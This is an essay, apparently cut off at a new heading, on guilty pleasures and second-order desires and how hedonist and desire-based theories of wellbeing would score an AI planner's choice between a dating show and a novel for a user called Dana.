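# Guilty pleasures and second-order desires: whether AI should honour enjoyment that people do not endorse

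## What a guilty pleasure is and why it is hard to score

A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys while feeling bad about enjoying it. Examples include junk food, reality television and songs people would rather not admit to playing. Most of these pleasures do little harm, and people usually mention them with a smile. They still raise an old question about what makes a life go well, because a person's enjoyment of an hour of television counts in its favour while their guilt about it counts against it.

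Developers of AI systems face that question in practice. Recommenders choose which video plays next, and assistants plan meals, evenings and whole weeks. A developer who wants such a system to leave its users better off has to give it a wellbeing objective, a measure of how well a person is doing, which the system is meant to raise. Eventually the developer has to decide how to score, or at least rank, an hour that someone both enjoyed and felt bad about.

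Philosophers distinguish first-order desires, which are for things or activities, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Wanting to watch a show is a first-order desire, and wishing one did not want to watch it is a second-order desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of a second-order volition is narrower. It means wanting a particular desire to be, or not to be, the one that moves one to act. Someone can have a second-order volition about a craving without wishing to be rid of it. She may be content to go on craving a show, since the craving gives her something to laugh about with friends, and want only not to act on it tonight.

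Guilt is a feeling that can occur with or without any of these. A person's reflective verdict is what she approves or disapproves of in her own wants and pleasures when she thinks them over, and unendorsed enjoyment is pleasure that goes against that verdict. A viewer who feels a pang of guilt at every episode because her parents disapproved of television, but sees nothing wrong with the show when she thinks about it, has a guilty pleasure that she endorses. Another viewer, who feels no guilt but calmly wishes she wanted the show less, has unendorsed enjoyment. A system that uses guilt to measure disapproval will misjudge both viewers.

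### Guilt, shame and embarrassment

"Feeling bad" is also a loose term that can mean guilt, shame or embarrassment. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns an act, from shame, which concerns oneself. Someone who has told a lie, for example, may feel guilty about the lie or ashamed of being a dishonest person (Togans and McConnell, 2025). Embarrassment concerns how one looks to others. *How Should I Feel About This?* (Togans, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind that research, adds that embarrassment mostly arises in front of other people and over lighter matters, where someone has broken a convention rather than a moral rule.

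Someone who watches a dating show might feel guilty because they think they should have spent the hour on something else. They might feel ashamed because they think only a shallow person likes such shows, or embarrassed because they don't want anyone at work to find out. A planner could spare them most of the embarrassment by keeping their viewing history private, but that wouldn't help if they think they wasted the hour.

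Some people who talk of guilty pleasures do not feel bad in any of these ways. Cooke (2019), in *'Guilty' pleasures are often worthwhile pleasures*, uses the term for anything that gives pleasure but that people hold in low regard, whether or not they feel guilty about it. Cooke argues that many such pleasures do not merit guilt and can contribute to a good life. According to Buckermann, in *Guilty Pleasures as Conspicuous Consumption*, people use the term to distinguish themselves, because calling a lowbrow pleasure guilty shows that they know better while they still enjoy it. If Buckermann is right, a user who tells an assistant "my guilty pleasure is dating shows" has given it rather weak evidence about how she feels.

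Even when the guilt is real, it can have very different grounds. The philosopher Ken Boyd contrasts liking Taylor Swift with eating meat. He argues that a person can generally ignore guilt about her musical taste, but cannot dismiss guilt that rests on recognisable moral reasons by calling the meal a guilty pleasure. The everyday phrase covers both cases, which is a good reason not to base a rule for an AI system on it.

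### Where the bad feeling comes from

Surveys suggest that few people believe in standards of taste that bind everyone. This counts against the idea that people feel bad because they know the show is poor and think poor work does not deserve their enjoyment, since that explanation depends on their believing in such standards. In a study across 19 countries, described by Cova in *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, researchers asked people to imagine someone disagreeing with them about whether a thing was beautiful. The least popular answer in every region was that one party was correct and the other was not, and between 4.8% and 22% of people chose it.

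Goffin and Cova (2019), in *An empirical investigation of guilty pleasures*, therefore asked people directly, in three studies. Many participants used the phrase for works that they liked but did not rate highly, and they did not really feel bad about liking them. Among those who did feel bad, the feeling was closer to shame than to guilt, and it had little to do with the artistic worth of the work. It was associated with agreeing with statements about personal norms, such as that the person they aspire to be would probably not enjoy this kind of thing, and about social expectations, such as that others would think less of them if they knew.

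Goffin and Cova call their conclusion tentative, and it covers only artworks. It matters here because the two kinds of norm give a planner different information. A gap between the viewer and the person she hopes to become seems to be something she cares about, while fear of what the neighbours would think may not reflect what she cares about at all. One questionnaire answer can easily combine the two.

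Togans and McConnell studied a wider range of pleasures and looked more closely at the emotions. They gave participants a definition from Goffin and Cova, "you enjoy it, but at the same time you feel bad about enjoying it", and asked them for their own example. Study 1 randomly assigned undergraduates (146 in the final sample) to describe either a guilty pleasure or the events of the previous morning. Study 2 (283 undergraduates) and Study 3 (202 adults recruited online, average age 38) asked everyone about a guilty pleasure, so they had no comparison group.

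Of the 559 people who described a guilty pleasure, 165 named something to eat and 157 named television, films or YouTube. Music was the next most common answer, with 53. Only 16 named something romantic or sexual, so the findings offer little evidence about the pleasures that people are most likely to condemn on moral or religious grounds.

Participants rated how strongly they felt each of nine emotions when thinking about the pleasure, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very strongly). The averages for the seven most relevant emotions were as follows.

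| Emotion | Study 1: guilty pleasure | Study 1: previous morning | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.38 | 3.38 | 5.54 | 5.16 |
| Contentment | 4.90 | 5.82 | 5.31 | 5.17 |
| Enthusiasm | 4.88 | 4.64 | 5.01 | 4.75 |
| Guilt | 4.49 | 2.04 | 4.01 | 4.62 |
| Shame | 3.63 | 1.96 | 3.49 | 3.78 |
| Embarrassment | 3.54 | 1.57 | 3.67 | 4.07 |
| Pride | 2.55 | 4.41 | 2.87 | 2.68 |

Guilt was more than twice as high as in the comparison group, 4.49 against 2.04. But amusement, contentment and enthusiasm were at least as strong as guilt in all three studies, and clearly stronger in Study 2. People found the guilty pleasure more amusing than an ordinary morning, but it was only about as exciting and made them somewhat less content.

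Guilt was also the strongest negative emotion in this study, whereas Goffin and Cova had found something closer to shame. The difference may come from the kinds of pleasure studied, since more than a quarter of these were food, and eating a biscuit is easier to see as a lapse than as a sign of one's character. The word "guilty" in the question may also have led people to name guilt. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

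The researchers had expected people to see their guilty pleasures in moral terms. They asked participants how far their attitude reflected their core moral beliefs, on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 5.31 for guilty pleasures and 6.10 for the previous morning, a difference that was not statistically significant and ran in the opposite direction to the prediction. People evidently feel guilty about crisps and dating shows without holding a moral conviction against them, which fits the finding that the guilt comes mostly from personal aspirations and social expectations.

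Togans and McConnell also asked people how likely they were to indulge alone and in front of others. In Study 1, the average fell from 6.26 out of 7 in private to 5.81 with a close friend and 2.96 with a stranger. Study 2 seemed to show that embarrassment and guilt matter in different settings. People who felt more embarrassed were less likely to indulge in company, but embarrassment was unrelated to indulging alone. People who felt guiltier were slightly less likely to indulge in private (a correlation of −0.12), and guilt was unrelated to indulging in company.

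Most of the pattern failed to replicate in Study 3. Embarrassment was still associated with less sharing among close friends and acquaintances, but guilt no longer predicted what people did in private. When the researchers pooled the two studies, embarrassment predicted less sharing with every audience, and a small link between guilt and private restraint reappeared. The evidence on embarrassment is reasonably solid, but the evidence on guilt is too unreliable to base a design on. A system could not safely infer that a person who watches alone feels more or less guilty.

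Participants in Study 3 also rated their motives on a seven-point scale. Stress relief scored highest (4.74), followed by boredom (4.15) and the pleasure as a planned reward (4.12). Uncontrollable habit scored 3.25. So for many people, a guilty pleasure is something they plan. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users simply fail to follow their better judgement, though people may prefer to describe their habits as rewards.

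### Measuring mixed feelings

Psychologists call it ambivalence when someone has positive and negative reactions to the same thing at the same time. A single scale from bad to good cannot capture this, and neither can a star rating or a thumbs-up. Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* that a person who marks the middle of the scale may feel little either way or may feel strongly both ways. Ratings away from the middle can hide ambivalence too. The paper cites earlier research in which people rated fruit and sweets about equally well on a single scale, and only separate questions about the good and bad sides showed that their feelings about the sweets were more mixed.

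The usual remedy is to ask two questions, one about how positive the person's reactions are, ignoring the negative ones, and one the other way round. Researchers then combine the answers, P for positive and N for negative, in a standard formula:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two reactions. The second is the distance between them, which the formula subtracts, so the score is high only when both reactions are strong and roughly equal. Suppose the scales run from 0 to 10. Someone with P = 7 and N = 5 has an average of 6 and a distance of 2, so her score is 4. Someone with P = 9 and N = 1 has an average of 5 and a distance of 8, so her score is −3. This negative score means only that her feelings are one-sided, since she feels almost pure pleasure.

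DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, note that the formula can be written more simply as three times the smaller reaction, minus the larger, all divided by two. An extra point on the weaker reaction therefore raises the score by 1.5, while an extra point on the stronger one lowers it by 0.5, whichever of the two is the pleasure. Someone with P = 5 and N = 7, who on balance dislikes the experience, gets the same score of 4 as someone with P = 7 and N = 5, who on balance likes it. The score measures how mixed a reaction is, not whether the experience was worth having. If a developer told a system to improve wellbeing by lowering the score, the system could succeed by removing either the guilt or the pleasure.

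The formula also misses much of how torn people feel. Researchers measure this felt conflict separately, by asking people how conflicted, mixed or indecisive they feel. In Study 1 of Togans and McConnell, both measures were higher for guilty pleasures than for the previous morning. The computed score was 3.23 against 1.45, and felt conflict was 5.73 against 3.43 on an 11-point scale. But the two measures often diverge in individuals. Priester and Petty (1996) tested several such formulas and found that their correlations with felt conflict ranged from 0.36 to 0.52, so even the best explained only about 27% of the variation between people.

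Part of the remainder comes from people wishing their reactions were different. DeMarree and colleagues asked 133 students about exercise, and half said they wanted a different attitude towards it, nearly always a more favourable one. The wider the gap between their actual and desired attitudes, the more conflicted the students felt, even after the researchers controlled for the mix of positive and negative reactions. The same held in a second study of ten topics, from abortion to Walmart. Wishing one liked exercise more is close to a second-order desire. These results suggest that such wishes affect how people feel about a thing, and that separate ratings of pleasure and displeasure will not capture them.

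The link between computed and felt ambivalence also depends on circumstances. Ng, See and Wallace (2022) found almost no relation between the two (a correlation of 0.09) among 136 students in Singapore, who answered questions about flu vaccination before and after reading a message in favour of it. The link was stronger when the style of the message suited the topic. Earlier experiments that they review found that it is also stronger when people have both sides in mind at once or have to choose. An AI planner that asks "the show or the novel tonight?" may therefore cause some of the conflict it records, whereas if it starts the next episode without asking, it may find a contented user whose mixed feelings have not come to mind.

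### Dana's evening

Suppose Dana has an AI planner that fills her free evenings, and its developer has told it to raise her wellbeing. Tonight it can offer her a dating show or a novel. She would rate her enjoyment of the show at 7 and her guilt about it at 4, while she would rate her enjoyment of the novel at 4 and feel no guilt. Her first-order desires for the show and the novel have strengths of 7 and 4. She also has a second-order volition, with a strength of 5, that her desire for the show not be the one that moves her.

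These illustrative numbers put enjoyment, guilt, wanting and wishing on one scale from 0 to 10, so that a 4 of guilt is as large as a 4 of pleasure. No study described here establishes that they can be compared this way, and the ambivalence formula relies on the same assumption when it subtracts N from P. The 7 for the show is the enjoyment Dana actually has, including any effect her guilt has already had on it.

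With Dana's enjoyment as P and her guilt as N, the formula gives 2.5 for the show and −2 for the novel. This means her feelings about the show are more mixed, which she could have reported without the formula, but it doesn't settle which one the planner should choose for the evening. The planner could go by how much she would enjoy each option, with or without subtracting her guilt. It could go by the strength of her wants, but it would then have to decide whether her wish about one of them counts as one more want or has authority over the others. It could also choose what she would approve of on reflection, or just let her pick.

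## The view that feelings count: pleasure minus guilt

The simplest option for the planner is to go by how each evening would feel to Dana. This option rests on hedonism about wellbeing, which Gregory's *Hedonism* (2015) describes as roughly the view that wellbeing depends wholly on how a person feels. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop draft by a present-day defender of the view, gives a fuller definition in two parts. First, pleasurable experience is the only thing that is good for anyone, and painful experience the only thing that is bad. Second, these experiences are good or bad only because they are pleasurable or painful. Under the second part, people who value pleasure for some further reason, such as that everyone happens to want it, don't count as hedonists.

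So guilt lowers wellbeing only by feeling bad. Sobel (2002), in *Varieties of Hedonism*, treats it as common ground among hedonists that only unpleasant experience can make someone worse off in itself. Dana's wish not to be moved by her desire for the show has a strength of 5, but a hedonist gives the wish no weight of its own. Only discomfort at going against it would count against the show, so nothing does if she notices that she is going against it and watches happily anyway.

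Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, applied the same reasoning to entertainment. In *The Rationale of Reward*, he wrote that the value of the arts of amusement is "exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield" and that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is equal in value to music and poetry. John Stuart Mill later quoted him as saying that push-pin is as good as poetry if the quantity of pleasure is equal. Bentham had not included that condition, and he thought push-pin had an advantage because everyone can play it, while only a few people enjoy poetry. A developer who agreed with Bentham would let the planner use reviews only to predict what Dana will enjoy.

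### Two accounts of pleasure

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. On the felt-quality account, pleasant experiences share a way of feeling, which Crisp calls a "feeling tone" in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006). The standard objection is that a good meal, a brisk walk and a piece of music seem to have no sensation in common. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness may be like the volume of a sound. A bell and a car horn sound nothing alike, yet anyone can rank them by loudness. In an earlier draft of the paper, Crisp rejects the comparison because people can hear how loud a sound is but cannot find any such common property in their pleasures. Crisp instead treats a pleasure there as an experience that someone wants because of how it feels. By 2006 Crisp was defending the felt-quality account against views of that kind.

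On the felt-quality account, Dana's enjoyment counts whatever she thinks of it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached the same result differently in *The Methods of Ethics*. He could find no single quality of feeling common to all pleasures, and he defined pleasure as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable while having it. He then considered a Stoic moralist who feels pleasure but refuses to regard it as at all desirable. Sidgwick replied that by recognising the feeling as pleasure, the moralist already judges it desirable as a feeling, even if his philosophy tells him that this judgement is an illusion. Dana may likewise judge her enjoyment desirable as a feeling, even if she does not endorse it.

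Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, also denies that there is any special feeling of "pleasure itself". On the attitudinal account associated with him, pleasure is being pleased about something. Because this attitude has an object, a person can be pleased about one thing and displeased about another at the same time. Dana can be pleased that the shy contestant got a second date, and displeased that this pleases her.

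On the felt-quality account, the planner adds up how pleasant Dana's feelings are and subtracts how unpleasant they are. On the attitude account, it adds up how pleased she is about each thing that pleases her and subtracts how displeased she is about each thing that displeases her. If her guilt stings, the planner subtracts it on both accounts.

But suppose a viewer enjoys the show at a strength of 7 and is displeased with herself for enjoying it at a strength of 3, though the displeasure doesn't feel bad. She scores 7 on the felt-quality account but 4 on the attitudinal account, which counts displeasure even when it involves no bad feeling. The attitudinal account can therefore include more of her disapproval, but only to the extent that she is displeased. A viewer who judges the show a waste of time but isn't displeased about it loses nothing on either account.

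### Scoring Dana's evening

If the planner counts pleasure alone, the show beats the novel by 7 to 4. Hedonists also count pain. Sidgwick treats it as negative pleasure, on a single scale whose neutral point he calls the hedonistic zero. Subtracting unpleasant feeling from pleasant feeling gives Dana's net affect. The show scores 7 − 4 = 3 and the novel 4 − 0 = 4, so the novel wins by one point. If Dana had rated her guilt at 3, the two would have tied.

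These figures hold only if the guilt lasts as long as the show. Sidgwick held that a mild feeling can amount to as much as a strong one if it lasts long enough. Suppose each option takes two hours, and multiply each rating by the hours it lasts. The novel comes to 8. The show comes to 14, minus 4 for each hour of guilt, so it stays ahead if the guilt lasts less than an hour and a half.

| Dana's guilt about the show | Show | Novel | Higher score |
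|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for fifteen minutes | 14 − 1 = 13 | 8 | Show |
| 4 for the whole two hours | 14 − 8 = 6 | 8 | Novel |
| 4 for half an hour, then 1 for six hours | 14 − 2 − 6 = 6 | 8 | Novel |
| 4 for the two hours and two hours afterwards | 14 − 16 = −2 | 8 | Novel |

In the third case, more than half of Dana's guilt comes after the show ends. A planner that stopped measuring then would score the show at 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 and choose wrongly by its own standard. It would miss two of the measures of a pleasure that Bentham lists in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*: purity, the chance that pain will not follow it, and fecundity, the chance that more pleasure will. The novel might gain on fecundity if Dana keeps thinking about it on the bus the next morning.

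The subtraction also assumes that one point of guilt cancels one point of pleasure. Suppose that it cancels *k* points, and that the guilt lasts as long as the show. The show then scores 7 − 4*k* and the novel scores 4, so the show wins whenever *k* is below 0.75. A developer who sets *k* at 1 because that seems neutral makes the novel win, 4 to 3.

There is no obvious way to find the right value. Sidgwick accepted that people compare pleasures with pains, since they often say that an experience was or wasn't worth the trouble, but he seriously doubted the reliability of systematic comparisons. Such comparisons assume that every pleasure and pain has a definite degree, and he conceded that experience cannot verify this assumption because people usually have to make the comparison in imagination.

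The planner could ask Dana whether two hours of the show, guilt included, would feel better than two hours of the novel, but it would have to ask about the feeling alone. Sidgwick argues that when people rank a less pleasant experience as "higher" or "nobler", they prefer something about the circumstances in which the feeling arises. If Dana says the novel is better because it is a more worthwhile way to spend an evening, a hedonist has to set that answer aside and ask again. Sidgwick thought people could compare feelings this way. He was confident that he could tell whether a tragedy or a farce would give him more pleasure, despite the different thoughts that came with each.

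In his draft, Crisp favours asking people repeatedly, during their experiences, how enjoyable they are. He suggests telling them to judge from a zero level, above which they would prefer having the experience to having none. He warns that repeated questions could irritate people and interrupt what they were enjoying, and that cultural attitudes for or against being happy could bias the answers. Such bias is a particular worry with guilty pleasures, because someone who thinks she shouldn't enjoy dating shows may understate how much she does.

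Under the attitudinal account, it is also hard to decide which feelings to count. In *Uneasy Pleasures*, Phillips describes confessing to a dislike of Goethe's *Faust*. She felt uneasy about the dislike, then slightly giddy at disowning a classic, then uneasy again because it was such a small rebellion. Guilty pleasures may have similar layers, since amusement was among the strongest emotions in Togans and McConnell's surveys. If Dana is amused by her own guilt, and that amusement has a strength of 2, her attitudinal score for the show rises from 3 to 5 and the show wins. But she may already have included the amusement in her 7, in which case the planner would count it twice.

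### The case for enjoying the show

Several writers on art and culture think that people like Dana should not feel guilty. Phillips finds a hint of puritanism in the phrase "guilty pleasure". She recounts that around 1800 German educators campaigned against "reading addiction", an excessive appetite for books, especially romance novels, which they blamed for unrealistic hopes of love and for masturbation. A seventeenth-century satirist reported that young women were hiding farces and adventure stories inside the covers of devotional books. Two centuries ago Dana might well have felt guilty about enjoying novels, and the planner would have subtracted that guilt from her pleasure.

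Bentham rejected the puritan attitude, which he called the principle of asceticism. He thought that if even a tenth of the world's people followed it consistently, they would turn the earth into a hell within a day.

Others attribute the guilt to snobbery. Buckermann argues that calling a show a guilty pleasure both flatters the speaker's taste and marks the show as shameful, which helps maintain the ranking of people by what they watch. He quotes the philosopher Drew Dalton, who traces the guilt to an expectation that art should teach people some truth about the world, not just entertain them. He also quotes the writer Fran Lebowitz, who finds it unbelievable that the phrase exists, unless the pleasure is killing people, and asks whether she is supposed to feel guilty about two bowls of spaghetti.

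Cooke also addresses a more serious argument: life is too short for all the worthwhile pleasures on offer, so perhaps people should skip the ones they hold in low regard, especially if those are also corrupting. Cooke uses pornography as the test case and argues that, without compelling evidence that it does harm, it can promote autonomy, knowledge and good relationships as well as give pleasure. A hedonist can accept only part of this defence, because hedonists think autonomy and knowledge improve a life only through the pleasant experiences they bring. A hedonist would also say that the shortness of life gives Dana a reason to choose the novel over the show only if the novel would feel better.

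The defence does not change the planner's sum for tonight. Guilt that comes from snobbery can feel as bad as other guilt, so the planner still subtracts 4. If Dana found the defence convincing and stopped feeling guilty, the show would score 7.

She might not find it convincing, though. In *Unpacking Our Guilty Pleasures*, Boyd (2020) admits to loving American football and stupid action films, and says he would like to be someone who enjoyed only highbrow entertainment and fine art. He may have absorbed that wish from snobs, or it may be an ideal he would keep after hearing everything Buckermann has to say about them.

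### Whether disapproval is only an ache

A critic of hedonism can object that the score leaves out what Dana's guilt is about. She feels bad because she thinks she is wasting her evening, but the planner counts this the same as an equally unpleasant headache. She wants to spend her evenings differently, and a pill that removed her guilt would raise her score without changing how she spends them.

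Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" raises the same worry about whole lives. Crisp's draft adapts it by comparing two people. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, chooses her own course in life and enjoys all of it. Q has been in a machine since birth that gives her experiences exactly like P's. Hedonists have to say that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this.

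He offers several replies that also apply to Dana. One is that people usually enjoy accomplishing things and running their own lives, and often become happier by pursuing these goals than by pursuing pleasure directly. A hedonist can therefore treat these values as useful rules of thumb. By this reasoning, the planner should treat Dana's disapproval as evidence of how she will feel. She may have noticed that evenings of television leave her flat the next day, even though she rates each episode highly. But this gives the planner a reason to listen to her only while her disapproval predicts her feelings. If a year of records showed that she was just as cheerful after television evenings as after others, the planner would no longer have that reason, though Dana might still disapprove.

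Crisp also questions such values because of their origins. People form them early, in response to what others praise, and he suggests that esteem for achievement may go back to the rewards that successful hunters received from their group. To him, pleasure seems to depend less on other people's opinions. This argument gives a viewer some reason to discount guilt she picked up from parents who disliked television, but less reason to discount a standard she has examined and kept. The origin of a value does not show that it is mistaken, and Crisp allows that pleasure has an evolutionary history too.

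In his last reply, Crisp asks what would remain of a good life without feeling. R does everything that P does but takes no pleasure in any of it, and Crisp doubts that her life has any value for her. For Dana, the equivalent would be a year of novels that she approved of and never enjoyed, which does sound like a poor year. The example supports the claim that a good life needs enjoyment, but it doesn't establish that enjoyment is all that matters once a life contains some. Dana's would contain some, since she would enjoy the novel at 4.

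### Malicious and degrading pleasures

Hedonists also seem to count pleasures that nobody should want at full value. Bentham accepted this, writing that even the pleasure a man takes in an enemy's pain is good in itself and, until it has bad consequences, worth as much as any other pleasure of equal intensity.

His mention of consequences points to the usual reply that malice tends to cause suffering, which counts too. This reply works less well for a viewer. Suppose Dana most enjoys seeing contestants humiliated. The producers filmed the episode months ago, and one more person watching it will hurt nobody.

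A hedonist about wellbeing can still say that there is something wrong with Dana's enjoyment. In his draft, Crisp stresses that hedonism, as he defines it, concerns only what is good for a person and is consistent with other values, such as moral and aesthetic ones. The evening could be good for Dana and still be a bad way for her to enjoy herself. For a developer, this means keeping any rule against cruel entertainment separate from the wellbeing objective. Otherwise the planner would have to understate how much Dana enjoys cruelty.

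Degrading pleasures are harder for the hedonist, because the complaint is that they have little value for the person who has them. Crisp illustrates the problem with a soul in heaven who must choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which lasts 77 years and is full of success and enjoyment. The other is the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure, like that of being drunk in a bath, but can last as long as the soul likes. If only pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life should be better.

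Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality. Critics object that if they are higher because they are more pleasant, quality adds nothing new, and if they are higher because they are nobler, he has given up hedonism. Crisp tries to keep quality within enjoyment. He imagines a woman who has enjoyed both an ice-cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. She enjoyed the book's wit, syntax and drawing of character, and she may find that no amount of lemonade could ever give her as much enjoyment. In that case, Haydn's life is better on pleasure alone. The same reasoning could favour Dana's novel only if she enjoyed it in that way, but she rated it 4 and the show 7.

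Crisp, who defends hedonism, then considers a harder case for it, in which an angel offers to alter the soul's desires so that it would passionately want oyster pleasures and love every minute of them. He concludes that the hedonist must accept that the oyster life would then be better, and suggests that people resist this because they judge it from their present preference for a life like Haydn's.

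Recommenders may be able to do something similar on a small scale by shaping the tastes they serve. Suppose that months of dating shows raised Dana's enjoyment of them from 7 to 9, left her guilt at 4 and spoiled her taste for novels. Her best available evening, measured as pleasure minus guilt, would rise from 4 to 5. A hedonist would have to call that an improvement, even if Dana would be dismayed to learn tonight that her tastes were going to change this way.

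## The view that every want counts, approved of or not

According to the desire theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and badly to the extent that she does not. Having her tastes changed is therefore bad for Dana in itself, because she doesn't want it, whereas a hedonist counts her dismay at the change only as an unpleasant feeling. The theory became most established among twentieth-century economists, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). They first used people's wants as a measurable sign of wellbeing, and later came to treat getting what one wants as wellbeing itself.

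Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) sets out the simplest version as a sum, which adds the strength of each fulfilled desire and subtracts the strength of each frustrated one. Only desires for things for their own sake count, so if Dana wants a faster internet connection purely to watch the show, getting one adds nothing by itself. She must also still want the thing while she is getting it. Sidgwick compared some prizes to Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. Such prizes add nothing to the sum because the person stops wanting them once she has them.

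How worthy a want is makes no difference to the sum. Heathwood imagines himself in a dentist's waiting room, happily listening to piped music while his twin listens to a Mozart concerto. If they want their music equally strongly, they are equally well off. A taste for Mozart may still serve the twin better over the years, since he is less likely to tire of it. Similarly, the planner could encourage Dana to read if novels would hold her interest longer than dating shows, but not because they are better art.

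### Two senses of wanting

Some philosophers would count only second-order desires towards wellbeing, and others only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects both restrictions and argues that a desire matters for wellbeing only if the person is genuinely attracted to what she wants, so that it appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it. He distinguishes this from wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, for whatever reason.

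Heathwood's main example is the last slice of pizza. Two friends both long for it, and one lies that she is full so the other can have it. She craves it all evening but would make the same choice again. In the behavioural sense she got what she most wanted, so a theory based on that sense implies that her sacrifice was in her own best interest. On Heathwood's version, she missed out on what appealed to her. He applies the same distinction to Warren Quinn's example of a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees. The man gains nothing from it, because a playing radio has no appeal for him.

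Dana's want for the show is probably an attraction, since she enjoys it at 7. But another viewer with the same viewing history may let the next episode start every night without looking forward to it. Choices are evidence of wanting in the behavioural sense, and at best they show which option someone wants more, not how much she wants it. A recommender that learns only from clicks therefore lacks the numbers needed to apply Heathwood's theory.

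The same distinction applies to Dana's wish about the show. Heathwood counts ideals a person truly cares about, but not ones she accepts coolly or grudgingly. He describes a smoker who resists constant cravings for a month because he believes smoking is bad for him. Not smoking has no appeal for him, so the month itself is bad for him, however much good it does him later. Similarly, if someone calmly thinks she ought to want dating shows less but isn't drawn to being like that, her wish doesn't count on this view.

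### Disapproval without a veto

If Dana does care about her wish, it counts as one more want, with its own strength. Guilt counts too. Heathwood thinks that part of feeling guilty is being repelled by what one has done, which is a real desire not to have done it. If the friend would have felt guilty enough about taking the pizza, giving it away could have been best for her after all.

Those who give second-order desires a larger role often have addiction in mind. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. He always has a supply, and neither the desire nor the drug feels pleasant or painful. Simply adding up his fulfilled desires implies that the injection improved his life, because it gave him a strong desire that he can fulfil every day. One proposed remedy is to count only the desires that a person wants to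 have.

Heathwood replies that this excludes too much, because animals and people who never think about their own desires would have nothing that could make their lives go well. He prefers to ask whether the drug appeals to the addict, since taking it does him no good if it doesn't. If it does appeal to him and has no side effects or other drawbacks, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits even if he wishes he were not addicted, much as people benefit from a new hobby they come to love.

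The point about animals is a good reason not to require second-order approval for every want. It doesn't show that such approval should carry no extra weight in people capable of it, and philosophers still dispute whether it has that authority.

### Adding up Dana's wants

Suppose Dana's wants for the show and the novel, and her wish about the show, are all real in Heathwood's sense. Leaving the wish aside, watching the show satisfies a want of strength 7 and frustrates one of strength 4, so the show scores 7 − 4 = 3. The novel scores 4 − 7 = −3.

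The effect of the wish depends on what she wishes. If she wishes she didn't want to watch the show, watching and reading both frustrate that wish, because she will want to watch tonight either way. If she has the second-order volition described earlier, and wants only that her desire for the show not move her to act, then watching frustrates the volition and reading fulfils it.

| Dana's wish, at strength 5 | Show | Novel | Higher score |
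|---|---|---|---|
| Not to have the want | 7 − 4 − 5 = −2 | 4 − 7 − 5 = −8 | Show |
| Not to be moved by the want | 7 − 4 − 5 = −2 | 4 − 7 + 5 = 2 | Novel |

A wish to be rid of the want cancels out of the comparison, however strong it is. A volition determines what Dana does that evening once its strength passes 3, the gap between her wants for the show and the novel. A questionnaire could easily miss the difference, since people with either wish might agree that they would like to be less keen on dating shows. The planner would do better to ask Dana what she would like to happen on an evening when she craves a dating show.

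The table covers only one evening. If a few months of reading would wear the craving away, Dana's wish to be rid of it would eventually come true, and a planner that counted those months might choose the novel in both cases. The table also leaves out Dana's guilt, which may just be how her wish feels to her. But if the guilt involves a separate want not to be watching, with a strength of 4, that want lowers the show's score by 4 and raises the novel's by 4. In the first row, the show then scores −6 and the novel −4, so the novel wins there too.

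Another difficulty is that the strength of a want changes. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) objects to using its strength at the time of fulfilment, because this would count shouting at another driver in road rage as more beneficial than finishing a book one has moderately wanted to write for years. Adding up fulfilment moment by moment also favours activities over achievements. If each moment lasts a second, watching a 90-minute film counts as 5,400 fulfilments and reaching the summit of Everest as one. Mariqueo-Russell would use a want's average strength over its lifetime and give more weight to wants that last. If Dana's craving peaks at 7 tonight but averages 3, and her other wants are steady, the novel comes out ahead in both rows even before the planner gives more weight to the wants she has had longer.

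Philosophers also disagree about whether an unsatisfied desire makes someone worse off. Shelly Kagan has objected that failing to get what one wants is only the absence of a benefit. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies that a cloudy day seems worse for someone who wants sun than for someone who doesn't care. But he tentatively concludes that the harm really comes from getting something one is averse to. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, illustrates the difference between desire and aversion with two violinists playing at a party. One would be thrilled to have the guests' attention but wouldn't mind being ignored, while the other takes attention for granted and hates being ignored. Having an audience is therefore very good for the first violinist, and lacking one is very bad for the second.

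Dana may likewise love the idea of the novel without minding if she misses it. Suppose she wouldn't mind missing either option, and that her wish is an aversion, either to having the want or to being moved by it. The show then scores 7 − 5 = 2 in both rows, while the novel scores −1 in the first and 4 in the second. The same options win as before, by half the margin. Subtracting points for missed options matters more if the planner can influence what Dana wants. If every missed attraction lowers her score, the planner can protect it by never mentioning a concert that has sold out.

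It could also raise her score by creating wants that are easy to fulfil. Suppose months of dating shows raised Dana's want for them to 9 and reduced her want for novels to 0, while her volition stayed at 5. By the original sum, her best evening would rise from 2 to 9 − 5 = 4. Heathwood discusses a man who wants a vacuum-powered haircutting device because of late-night advertising. Heathwood thinks the man is better off if he is still glad to have it after it arrives, however the want arose. Dana's wish to keep her present tastes counts against the change, but on this version it stops counting once she no longer minds the change.

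### What a better-informed Dana would want

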